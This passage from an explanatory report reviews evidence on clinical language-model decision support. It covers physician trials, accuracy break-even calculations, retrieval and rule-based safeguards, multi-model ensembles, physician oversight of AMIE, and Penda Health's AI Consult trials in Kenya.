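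Some of that gap may be due to differences in prompting. The researchers had refined the prompt they gave GPT-4, while many of the physicians had little experience with chatbots. The model's score also comes from only three runs through six cases. The benefit may have been so much smaller than in the RaDaR trial because the researchers excluded "exceedingly rare cases". Their physicians already scored 74%, so they had less to gain than the RaDaR physicians, who got one rare disease in eight right.

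GPT-4 was more useful for deciding what to do next. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about tests and treatment between November 2023 and April 2024. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it, who scored 35.7%. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

The higher scores don't seem to reflect safer answers. The graders gave points for good decisions but didn't deduct any for bad ones. When they rated potential harm separately, they judged that 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it could cause severe harm.

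The most recent and detailed evidence comes from the physician study that Wu and colleagues ran in April 2026 as part of NOHARM. Each of 101 US physicians wrote care plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. This produced 606 plans, which the researchers scored the same way as the models' plans.

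Access to AI improved the physicians' scores modestly, but they still scored below the leading LLMs working alone. Only 72 of the 101 physicians had a recorded exchange with the GPT-5.4 assistant. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more didn't lead to better scores.

GPT-5.4 often recommended an appropriate step that the physician then left out of the plan. Physicians also included appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, including its mistakes, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4 as the physicians had used it.

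This doesn't mean that doctors should accept every recommendation. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a busy physician may do without writing down. Some of the advice that looks ignored was therefore probably followed but not recorded.

Distrust may explain part of the rest. Medical Economics describes "algorithm aversion", the tendency to override advice from software even after learning that the software is more accurate than people. About three-quarters of the studies on the subject found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. A hospital, or even a single doctor, can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. For example, a doctor might overrule a model on heart failure but defer to it on porphyria.

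### How accurate advice has to be

Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is right and on how doctors respond to it. Suppose doctors diagnose a group of rare diseases correctly 30% of the time without help. After correct advice they are right 75% of the time, and after wrong advice 20% of the time. If the model is right with probability p, their accuracy with advice is:

accuracy = 75% × p + 20% × (1 − p)

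This is above 30% when p is more than 10 ÷ 55, or about 18%. For 1,000 patients, the results would be:

| How often the model is right | Right diagnoses gained | Right diagnoses lost | Doctors' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 90 | 25.5% |
| 18% | 81 | 82 | 29.9% |
| 50% | 225 | 50 | 47.5% |
| 80% | 360 | 20 | 64.0% |

The break-even point is low because these doctors have a lot to gain and little to lose. But even when the model is right 80% of the time, 20 patients miss a diagnosis that their doctors would otherwise have made. These patients are hard to identify afterwards because nobody knows what the doctor would have decided alone.

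Specialists need a much better model. The general formula is:

break-even point = (unaided − after wrong advice) ÷ (after correct advice − after wrong advice)

If a specialist is right 80% of the time alone, 90% after correct advice and 60% after wrong advice, the model must be right about 67% of the time for the specialist to break even. The same tool could therefore improve a family doctor's accuracy while lowering a specialist's.

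The counts that Chanda and colleagues published make it possible to do a similar calculation with real doctors:

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physicians right before | Physicians right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 73% | 90% |
| Wrong | 92 | 52% | 34% |

On these figures, CORA had to be right about 53% of the time to help on average, and it was right 87.5% of the time. Before they saw CORA's answers, the physicians also did worse on the questions it got wrong, the same overlap that Yu and colleagues found. This overlap makes doctors a weaker safeguard, but it also leaves fewer correct answers that a wrong suggestion could change.

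Clinicians may have very little accuracy to lose when diagnosing the hardest patients. GPT-5.3 ranked the right disease first for only 16.7% of patients at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, just below the 18% in the invented example. But other doctors had already failed to diagnose those patients, so clinicians' unaided accuracy would be far below 30%, and the break-even point would be lower too.

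All of these calculations give losing a correct diagnosis the same weight as gaining one, which may be wrong for a high-risk patient. Suppose the doctor would have ordered the porphobilinogen test, but the model's advice leads her to diagnose epilepsy and prescribe phenytoin. The woman loses the right diagnosis and gets a drug that can make her illness worse. If such a loss counts ten times as much as a gain, the break-even point in the first example rises from 18% to 69%.

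## Safeguards built into the software

Clinicians don't catch every error, so developers try to stop some errors before they reach a clinician. Some safeguards give the model better information, and others check or revise what it has written. Most target one kind of error, and a few can make the answer worse.

### Retrieval from medical sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program looks through guidelines, textbooks and papers for passages similar to the doctor's question and adds the closest matches to the prompt. This should reduce invented facts and help the model answer questions about diseases identified after it was trained.

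Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, checked each step of this process separately. They took 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam, and listed the facts a good answer to each must include. Medical experts read the passages that a typical research system retrieved. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of the questions none did. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama 3.1 8B used them in its answer.

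Retrieval also led models to omit facts. When the passages lacked a required fact, Llama included it 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered from memory. Experts judged 62% of GPT-4o's answers factual with retrieval, down from 68% without it. For the woman with porphyria, a search for "abdominal pain, normal scans" would probably return pages about irritable bowel syndrome, and a model that might have mentioned porphyria without those pages could leave it out.

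The researchers then tried two repairs. The model first reasoned about the case and searched for what its reasoning suggested, and a filter trained on the experts' ratings removed irrelevant passages. The table gives the change in accuracy on 1,278 published cases from *JAMA*, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval:

| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Repaired retrieval |
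|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The strongest model did not improve, perhaps because its training had already covered most of what the sources contain, so irrelevant passages could only make its answers worse. The model's own mistakes can also misdirect the repaired search. In one child's case, the model first suggested parvovirus, searched for that, and never retrieved the evidence for ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne infection the child had.

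These results seem to conflict with NOHARM, where the four clinical tools that search for documents had the lowest rates of severe error, and with liteOdyssey's large gains on poorly catalogued diseases. The most likely explanation is that retrieval helps when the model lacks a fact and the source has it. The clinical tools may also owe some of their lead to better sources or carefully written built-in instructions, and NOHARM can't separate these causes. A hospital can test whether retrieval helps by running the same LLM on its own cases with and without retrieval, as Kim and colleagues recommend.

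### More accuracy, but not always fewer dangerous errors

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) examined whether changes that make a model more accurate also make it safer. The researchers gave 34 LLMs 200 multiple-choice radiology questions in text form. Before the test, a radiologist had marked each option that could lead to meaningful harm if a doctor acted on it. Choosing one of these options counted as a high-risk error, and the error also counted as confident if the model gave much the same answer each time the researchers repeated the question.

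| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Confident high-risk errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Simple retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Multi-step retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Expert's note plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Expert's note | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

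In multi-step retrieval, software searches repeatedly and writes up its findings for the model. This raised accuracy by 4.6 points compared with giving the model only the question, but the rate of confident high-risk errors was still 8.0%. Multi-step retrieval was more accurate than simple retrieval but led to slightly more high-risk errors.

Notes written by a radiologist who knew the right answer had by far the largest effect, but this result shows how well the models can use ideal evidence, which no search tool will reliably provide. A single distracting sentence raised high-risk errors by about a third but lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

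The divergence is smaller than the paper's title suggests. In all six conditions, between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, so dangerous errors mostly fell along with other errors. Out of 200 questions, the two retrieval methods differed by only one or two high-risk errors and by nearly five confident errors. A second radiologist also agreed with the first on only 60% of the high-risk labels. Still, a hospital that looked only at accuracy would have chosen multi-step retrieval without learning that it produced more confident dangerous errors than the simpler method.

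### Combining LLMs with phenotype and gene databases

DeepRare and liteOdyssey let an LLM consult databases as it works. A simpler hybrid runs an LLM and a phenotype-matching program side by side and merges their lists. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis*, did this with Phenomizer, an older program that compares a patient's phenotype terms with catalogued disease profiles. A small neural network estimates how much to trust each list for the patient in question, mainly from how well the top suggestions fit the findings. Each disease then gets a score:

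score = w × (1 ÷ rank in Phenomizer's list) + (1 − w) × (1 ÷ rank in the LLM's list)

Here w is the weight given to Phenomizer, and a disease missing from a list scores zero for that list. Suppose Phenomizer ranks porphyria first and hereditary angioedema, another rare cause of abdominal attacks, fourth, while the LLM ranks angioedema first and porphyria third. If w is 0.6, porphyria scores higher, at 0.73 to angioedema's 0.55, but if w is 0.3, angioedema scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.53.

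The researchers added DeepSeek-V4-Flash after they had trained the network on other models. The hybrid ranked the right disease first in 21.8% of cases, compared with 16.6% for DeepSeek alone and 12.2% for Phenomizer alone. The LLM can supply diseases that Phenomizer ranks too low, and Phenomizer supplies evidence that the LLM can't invent. In tests with eight other LLMs, 90.8% of the hybrid's correct answers were in Phenomizer's top 100, so a doctor could see which of the patient's findings matched the disease. When the hybrid put a disease from outside that list first, it was right only 10.3% of the time, so a doctor should be much more sceptical of those suggestions.

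Jiang and colleagues also found that the usual tests overstate the accuracy of phenotype-matching programs. In about three-quarters of the cases, the profile of the patient's disease was based partly on the paper that described the patient. When the researchers removed the findings that came only from that paper, Phenomizer's recall at 1 fell from 44.8% to 12.2%. Exomiser uses similar profiles, so this overlap may account for part of its lead over LLMs in the benchmark by Reese and colleagues. But correcting for it may favour the LLMs, which could have been trained on the same papers.

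*RareCollab* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines an LLM with genetic evidence. The software first narrows the patient's variants to a shortlist. A small LLM then assesses four kinds of evidence separately: the patient's RNA (which can reveal genes that aren't working normally), the fit with the patient's findings, earlier reports of the variant, and computer predictions of damage. A final step combines the four assessments into a ranking.

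RareCollab ranked the right gene first for 62% of 119 diagnosed patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, and in the top ten for 94%. The same LLM scored only 14% and 49% when it received all the evidence at once, which suggests that dividing up the task matters as much as having the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 33% and 79% using only the patients' findings, but it chose from the shortlist that RareCollab had prepared.

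RareCollab depends heavily on earlier reports of the same variant. Without them, it ranked the right gene first in only 39% of cases. That lower figure is probably a better guide to its accuracy for a patient whose variant nobody has reported before.

### Rule-based checks

A rule-based check works on structured data. It takes the drug and dose from a proposed prescription, looks up the patient's diagnoses, other medicines, weight, kidney function and pregnancy status, and compares them with rules written by experts. One rule might block magnesium sulphate for anyone with myasthenia gravis. Another might flag a meropenem dose below the minimum for a child's weight and type of dialysis. That rule would have caught the low dose Claude recommended for the 2-year-old on dialysis. The same input always gives the same result, however persuasive the LLM's explanation is.

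These checks target errors of commission with drugs and can find errors that an LLM misses, as UpToDate's checker did in the intensive-care study by Ceylan and colleagues. There is much less direct evidence on whether adding such a checker to an LLM protects patients, so the case for adding one rests mainly on how the checks work.

A rule can use only recorded information, so the magnesium rule would have missed the pregnant woman's unrecorded myasthenia. A more careful rule would use the pyridostigmine on her medicine list to trigger a question about whether she has the disease. Rules can also fail when a plan is written in prose, because software must first extract the drug and dose, and an LLM used for this can get them wrong. Experts may never have written rules for the rarest diseases.

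A checker can give too many warnings, as GPT-5 did in the intensive-care study. Hospitals could reduce this risk by blocking only the most dangerous combinations and listing the rest for a pharmacist to review.

### Missing information and dangerous diagnoses

Software can prompt for missing facts before the model answers. It could withhold a dose until the doctor has entered the patient's weight and kidney function, or prompt for the pregnancy status of a 31-year-old woman. These prompts are meant to prevent errors caused by gaps in the record, which a check of the answer may not find.

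The evidence for this safeguard is mostly indirect. The free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected suggest that models can often identify missing information. Claude's results on DiagRare suggest that asking what the doctor has already ruled out could also help.

A doctor in a hurry may guess, though, and a wrong entry can be worse than a blank one because later checks will rely on it. A fixed set of questions would also rarely include the colour of the patient's urine. An LLM could choose more specific questions, but it is unlikely to ask about urine unless it has already identified porphyria as a possible diagnosis.

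Another safeguard checks the model's draft differential against a list of dangerous diagnoses. For sudden abdominal pain in a young woman, the list might include ectopic pregnancy and a twisted ovary, and the model would have to name the finding that excludes each one. This is meant to prevent premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis too early.

Improving a model's diagnoses in general may not be enough to catch these conditions. In a blinded review of 40 dermatology patients, Kim and colleagues found that the repaired retrieval produced more appropriate suggestions than ordinary retrieval or no retrieval. But all three approaches missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 patients. The study didn't test whether an explicit list would have caught them.

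Such a list has to be short. If doctors test for ten conditions and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, a patient with none of them has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Porphyria probably wouldn't be on a list of ten for abdominal pain. This safeguard will therefore probably help high-risk patients with a common emergency more than people with rare diseases.

### Declining to answer

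A system can decline to answer when its confidence is low or its search finds nothing relevant. The aim is to tell the user that it has no reliable answer instead of confidently giving a made-up one.

Poor calibration makes it hard to determine when the software should decline to answer. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer. Without retrieval, confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. On their figures, software that blocked every answer below 80% confidence would still have let through about two-thirds of the high-risk errors. With multi-step retrieval, it would have let through more than three-quarters. A higher threshold would block more errors but also more correct answers.

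Refusing to answer can be an error of omission, as NOHARM's results for doing nothing showed. A refusal is safer if it includes a next step for the doctor. For the woman with porphyria, the software could report that it found no reliable safety data on the proposed seizure drug and suggest calling a porphyria centre before giving the drug.

### Letting other models revise a plan

A second model can check the first one's plan for harmful advice and missing steps. The December 2025 version of NOHARM tested this with an "Advisor" model that wrote the plan and "Guardian" models that revised it. Wu and colleagues found that three-model teams scored 8.0 points higher on safety than single models, and that teams of different models did better than less varied teams.

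A hospital would presumably start with the best single model, so the gain over an average model may overstate the benefit. In the 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues tested three leading models in several arrangements, in which a model reviewed its own plan, models worked in a chain, or one model merged plans that the others had written separately. The teams clearly beat the best single model only when a strong model wrote the final plan. A poor choice of models or order could make the plans worse, presumably because a weak reviewer can delete a necessary step or add a harmful one.

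Models scored an average of 2.6 points higher on the benchmark's main measure when they reviewed a different model's plan than when they reviewed their own. Wu and colleagues infer that models from different companies make partly different errors. Which model did the final review mattered more than using a variety of models, so a hospital should probably choose its strongest model for the final review and then consider how to vary the others.

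### How RareLens uses disagreement

*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a panel of LLMs assesses the same patient independently. Each model gives its suggested diagnoses, the findings that support them and its reasoning. A machine-learning step, trained on cases with known answers, then weighs these responses and produces one ranked list. This step can learn when to give more weight to a model that disagrees with the others, whereas a simple vote would tend to discard a correct diagnosis that only one model suggested.

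The models disagreed a great deal. Together they suggested an average of 26.7 different diagnoses per patient at the first visit, and two models' top-five lists typically had only one or two diseases in common. The table compares how often the first suggestion was correct, or for treatment appropriate, with the result for GPT-5, the best single model tested:

| Task | Test cases | RareLens | GPT-5 |
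|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis at the first visit | 8,567 | 65.5% | 57.1% |
| Diagnosis after test results | 8,567 | 88.4% | 81.0% |
| Treatment | 452 | 89.8% | 83.0% |

At the first visit, RareLens also ranked the right diagnosis first in 15.3% of the cases that at least ten single models got wrong. It beat averaging and voting on every task, so its learned weighting improves on simpler ways of combining the same answers.

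A treatment plan can start with an appropriate suggestion and still omit something the patient needs. RareLens made an average of 8.7 appropriate and 1.3 inappropriate recommendations per case. Only 1.8% of its recommendations were high-risk, the lowest share of any system tested. But at about ten recommendations per plan, that is roughly one high-risk recommendation for every five or six plans.

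The RareLens team also compared the system with 23 physicians on a separate set of cases, 371 of them rare. Working alone, the physicians both recognised that the disease might be rare and diagnosed it at the first visit in 7.0% of the rare cases. The figure was 32.4% for physicians using RareLens and 52.3% for RareLens alone. The physicians committed to an answer before they saw the system's output, which may have made them less willing to change it.

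Most of the rare cases probably came from published reports, which may have been in the LLMs' training data. The single models in the comparison are also older than those in use in December 2026. RareLens took 11 minutes and cost about 46 cents in model fees per case, so the wait is a bigger obstacle in a busy clinic than the cost.

RareLens can also screen patients at their first visit for signs of any rare disease. It flagged 77.8% of patients who had one and 6.5% of those who didn't, and 82% of its flags were correct. But more than a quarter of the patients in the data had a rare disease. If 1 in 200 patients at an ordinary clinic had an undiagnosed rare disease, only about 6% of the flags would be correct.

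### Why agreement is weak evidence

A doctor who treats several models as independent experts may trust their agreement too much, because the models can share errors. If three models each got 20% of four-option questions wrong, with independent errors spread randomly among the wrong options, all three would choose the same wrong option on about 0.09% of questions (0.2³ ÷ 9). Wind and colleagues tested four teams of three models and found that, without retrieval, all three members chose the same wrong answer on an average of 5.9% of questions, more than 60 times as often.

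Majority voting therefore didn't help much. The teams did better than the average model in the study, but on average no better than their own best member. With simple retrieval, all three models in a team of large models gave the same wrong answer on 9.0% of questions, and these unanimous errors made up more than two-thirds of the team's errors.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two closely related Llama models both answered a benchmark question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. So did more accurate models, which is a difficulty for hospitals because those are the models they would want to combine.

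Different companies' models can share errors too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper also points to overlapping training text and similar training from human feedback as possible causes.

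Shared training text matters especially for rare diseases. If the only published case report on a disease contains a mistake, every model trained on it can repeat the mistake. Retrieval doesn't solve this if each model fetches the same report.

Agreement between two models should reassure a doctor less when the models often make the same errors. Suppose the first model has a 60% chance of being right, and the second agrees with it 80% of the time when it is right. If the second model repeats the first model's wrong answers only 5% of the time, agreement raises the chance that the answer is right to 96%. If it repeats them half the time, the chance rises to only 71%.

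The wide disagreement in RareLens doesn't contradict this. Its models could name any of thousands of diseases, while the radiology models had only four or five options, which made them more likely to pick the same wrong one. Models can also differ on most suggestions and still share a bias towards common diseases. If two chatbots both diagnose irritable bowel syndrome in the woman with porphyria, they may be repeating that bias. A porphobilinogen test would be a much better second opinion, because its errors don't depend on the text the models were trained on.

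## Checks by clinicians and hospitals

Software can't stop every error, so hospitals also need people to check the model's advice before it reaches the patient. The main arrangements differ in who does the checking, what that person can see and whether they can stop a drug or a discharge:

| Arrangement | Who checks | Information available | Time | Who can stop the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor records a diagnosis, then sees the model's | Treating doctor | The patient, the record and the model's answer | During the visit | Treating doctor |
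| Model reviews the doctor's plan | Model, then treating doctor | For the model, only what the doctor has typed | Seconds for the model's review | Treating doctor |
| Physician approves every output | A second physician | The conversation and a drafted plan, but usually not the patient | Minutes per patient | The second physician |
| Specialist or team reviews high-risk cases | Pharmacist, specialist or panel | The full record, and sometimes extra tests | Minutes to weeks | The reviewer, if the hospital holds the order until then |

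In the first two arrangements, the treating doctor makes the plan and decides whether to change it. The last two add a second person, which costs more and can delay care.

### Asking the model before or after deciding

Doctors who record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's answer should be less likely to anchor on it, but the evidence that this order works better is mixed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared this order with the reverse among 70 US physicians. The trial used a custom version of GPT-4 that made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's and commented on the differences.

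Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the model after answering and 85% when they saw its answer first. The two orders didn't differ significantly overall, but physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Consulting the model first is not necessarily safer. The model scored about 90% by itself, so physicians had little bad advice to resist. When physicians answered first, consulting the model improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

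Everett and colleagues also found that the model may anchor on the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the model went first. So if a doctor types "irritable bowel syndrome" and asks for a review, the model's agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. Software could reduce this problem by making the model finish its own list before it receives the doctor's.

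*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested the effect of bad advice more directly, but outside medicine, with 240 trainee teachers. Those with AI received 12 recommendations, half of them misleading. Participants who made their own judgement first were less easily misled.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) had 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists in France, diagnose difficult kidney cases, then showed some of them GPT-5's suggestions. Doctors who saw the suggestions included the right disease in their final top three diagnoses in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1% of cases.

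In the trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors corrected only 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had suggested the right disease. The researchers also report that 1 of 69 right answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, but the 69 seem to be all the answers that were right at first, including those followed by a correct suggestion. The trial therefore doesn't show how often doctors resist bad advice.

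Doctors in the GPT-5 group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw its suggestions, compared with 37.2% for doctors in the group without AI. The difference could be due to chance, or doctors who expect help may put less effort into their first answer. In that second case, hospitals that require doctors to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's could get hasty diagnoses.

Patients may like a requirement that doctors make an assessment before getting AI support. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people who read about fictional consultations tended to prefer this order.

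### Warning signals

Another way to help the treating doctor is to mark the advice that most needs checking, for example with a traffic-light rating beside each answer. A signal like this can be wrong, though. If it marks bad advice green, the doctor may check that advice less carefully than if there had been no signal. Suppose doctors catch 50% of the model's errors without a signal, 90% of errors marked red and 20% of errors marked green. If r is the share of errors that the signal marks red:

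share of errors caught = 90% × r + 20% × (1 − r)

Compared with having no signal, a signal that marks 80% of errors red raises the share caught to 76%, while one that marks only 30% red lowers it to 41%. The signal helps only if it marks more than about 43% of errors red.

Some plausible signals would not meet that standard. In the radiology tests by Wind and colleagues, a cut-off of 80% confidence would have flagged only about a third of high-risk errors. A signal that performs well on average across all patients could still miss an even larger share of errors on rare diseases, where models are often confidently wrong.

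The software can also wrongly mark good advice red. If it rates an answer by how many models agree with it, a correct suggestion of porphyria from one model could get a red light because the others all suggested irritable bowel syndrome. A doctor who already doubts the suggestion would then have another reason to dismiss it. Hospitals should therefore test how often the signal is wrong separately for rare diseases and high-risk patients.

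### A physician approves every output

Google has tested a stricter arrangement with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), an LLM-based system that interviews patients. The version in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) takes the patient's history but must not give individual medical advice. A second program checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it.

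AMIE then writes a note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician sees these beside the full conversation and can edit them. The physician either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. Nothing goes to the patient without the approval of the physician, who stays responsible for the decision.

The researchers tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as AMIE under the same rules. The overseeing physicians didn't know who had conducted each interview.

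AMIE's questions covered about 64% of the warning symptoms on the examiners' list, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. Its first diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the doctors and 63% for the other clinicians. Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

But the physicians were a weak check on the diagnosis. Their edits improved it in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Independent evaluators approved of the overseeing physician's decision in just half of AMIE's cases. In the other half, they usually thought the note needed different edits. In one example, AMIE's note didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care.

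The comparison is unfair to the clinicians in some ways, since they don't normally take a history by text while withholding all advice. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians. The physicians overseeing AMIE were also working in an unfamiliar way and might improve with practice.

AMIE has since been used with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), it interviewed 100 people before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version ran on Gemini 2.5 models and did tell patients about possible diagnoses. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE's advice could cause harm, or if the patient asked.

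The supervisors never stopped a conversation, but they spoke to patients about three conversations: once to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when to seek urgent help and once to correct AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. If an event never happens in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as roughly 3 ÷ n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which is 3% for 100 conversations.

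The next check, review by the clinician who would see the patient, was less reliable. The clinic gave that clinician AMIE's transcript and summary, but in 16 of the 60 survey responses, clinicians said they had had no chance to review them. For another 38 visits, the clinician didn't return the survey. When a trainee saw the patient, only the trainee received the transcript, although a senior doctor had to oversee the final plan.

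The study also provides little evidence about high-risk patients, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the researchers excluded people with known pregnancies or mental health complaints. Having a physician watch each conversation would be too expensive for routine use, so this safeguard is best suited to early trials.

### Specialist review of high-risk cases

A hospital could reserve its most expensive checks for the patients who most need them. For example, it could require a pharmacist to approve any AI-supported prescription for a patient on dialysis, or a neurologist to approve new drugs for someone with myasthenia gravis. These reviewers have knowledge that the treating doctor lacks and that another generalist might also lack.

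There is little direct evidence for this arrangement. Even with Claude's help, pharmacists in the Singapore study by Ong and colleagues missed a third of the prescribing errors that could cause serious harm, so a single specialist review won't catch everything.

Specialists also have limited time. If a hospital makes 1,000 AI-supported decisions a day, flags 10% of them and spends ten minutes on each review, it needs about 17 hours of specialist time every day. A longer list of triggers could leave reviewers so rushed that they approve almost everything. Some patients also can't wait in a review queue. The pregnant woman with severe pre-eclampsia and myasthenia needs a specialist on the phone within minutes.

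Patients whose risk nobody has recognised are the hardest to include in these checks. A rule for known porphyria does not help a woman whose porphyria has been recorded as irritable bowel syndrome. A rule based on her history might work better, such as one requiring a specialist's opinion after a third emergency visit for the same unexplained symptom. It would have flagged her one visit earlier, but it would also flag many patients with common conditions.

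### Results from clinics in Kenya

The best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical education and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review their notes and plans. The first version, introduced in February 2024, worked only when the clinician pressed a button. The second runs automatically at several points in the visit and gives one of three signals:

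- **Green** means no concerns.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read.
- **Red** means a serious safety concern. The clinician must read the warning before continuing, but can still keep the original plan.

Three studies cover these versions, and their results for errors look better than their results for patients:

| Study and period | Errors and quality of care | Patients' outcomes |
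|---|---|---|
| Safety review, July to September 2024 | Potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of 1,469 records | Follow-up found no resulting injuries |
| Quality-improvement study, January to April 2025 | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% not feeling better with AI and 4.3% without, not a significant difference |
| Randomised trial, April to July 2025 | Better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes | Treatment failed for 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, not a significant difference |

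The safety review in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful advice reached the final record in 67 of 115 cases (58%). Clinicians acted on helpful advice in only about 22% of the cases where it could have reduced a risk, which makes it look as if they preferred harmful advice.

The explanation may be less alarming, because when the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, they found many in which GPT-4o's output supported a mistake the clinician had already made. In those cases, a clinician who changes nothing counts as following harmful advice, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing the plan. The output could still do harm if it ended the clinician's doubts.

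The quality-improvement study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits. Penda had randomly given the automatic version to half its clinicians. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used AI. By their ratings, clinicians with AI avoided one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

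The effects are large, but the raters saw only the written record. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better even if treatment doesn't change. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The randomised trial is the strongest of the three studies. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, then enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

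The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Differences between clinics probably explain the reversal. One clinic had 329 of the analysed patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other group, so the raw comparison is partly a comparison between clinics. After adjustment, the likely effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

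Experts in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red warning alerts and judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of the reviewed cases and partly followed it in 57.3%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28.4% of the time.

No serious harm in the trial was linked to AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. With no such events among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600. At Penda, which has more than 1,000 visits a day, that rate would mean about four serious harms a week. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

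The trial would be expected to include about one patient with a rare disease that affects 1 in 10,000 people. Only 1.5% of its patients were over 55, an age group more likely to take many medicines. It excluded routine antenatal visits and patients who needed emergency care.

The 14-day limit could also hide a benefit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent the child home, he might have seemed well two weeks later, and the visit would then have counted as a success on the trial's main measure. One case can't show how often this happens, but the same problem would affect any short trial that included patients with slow or intermittent diseases such as porphyria.

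These results apply to GPT-4o, which is much older than the leading models of December 2026. Newer models may give better advice, but clinicians will still have to notice and act on it.

### Testing a tool locally

Penda found several problems only by testing the tool in its own clinics. Early versions called for tests the clinics didn't have and raised too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it responded too slowly for its advice to be useful. Engineers got the average response time below three seconds.

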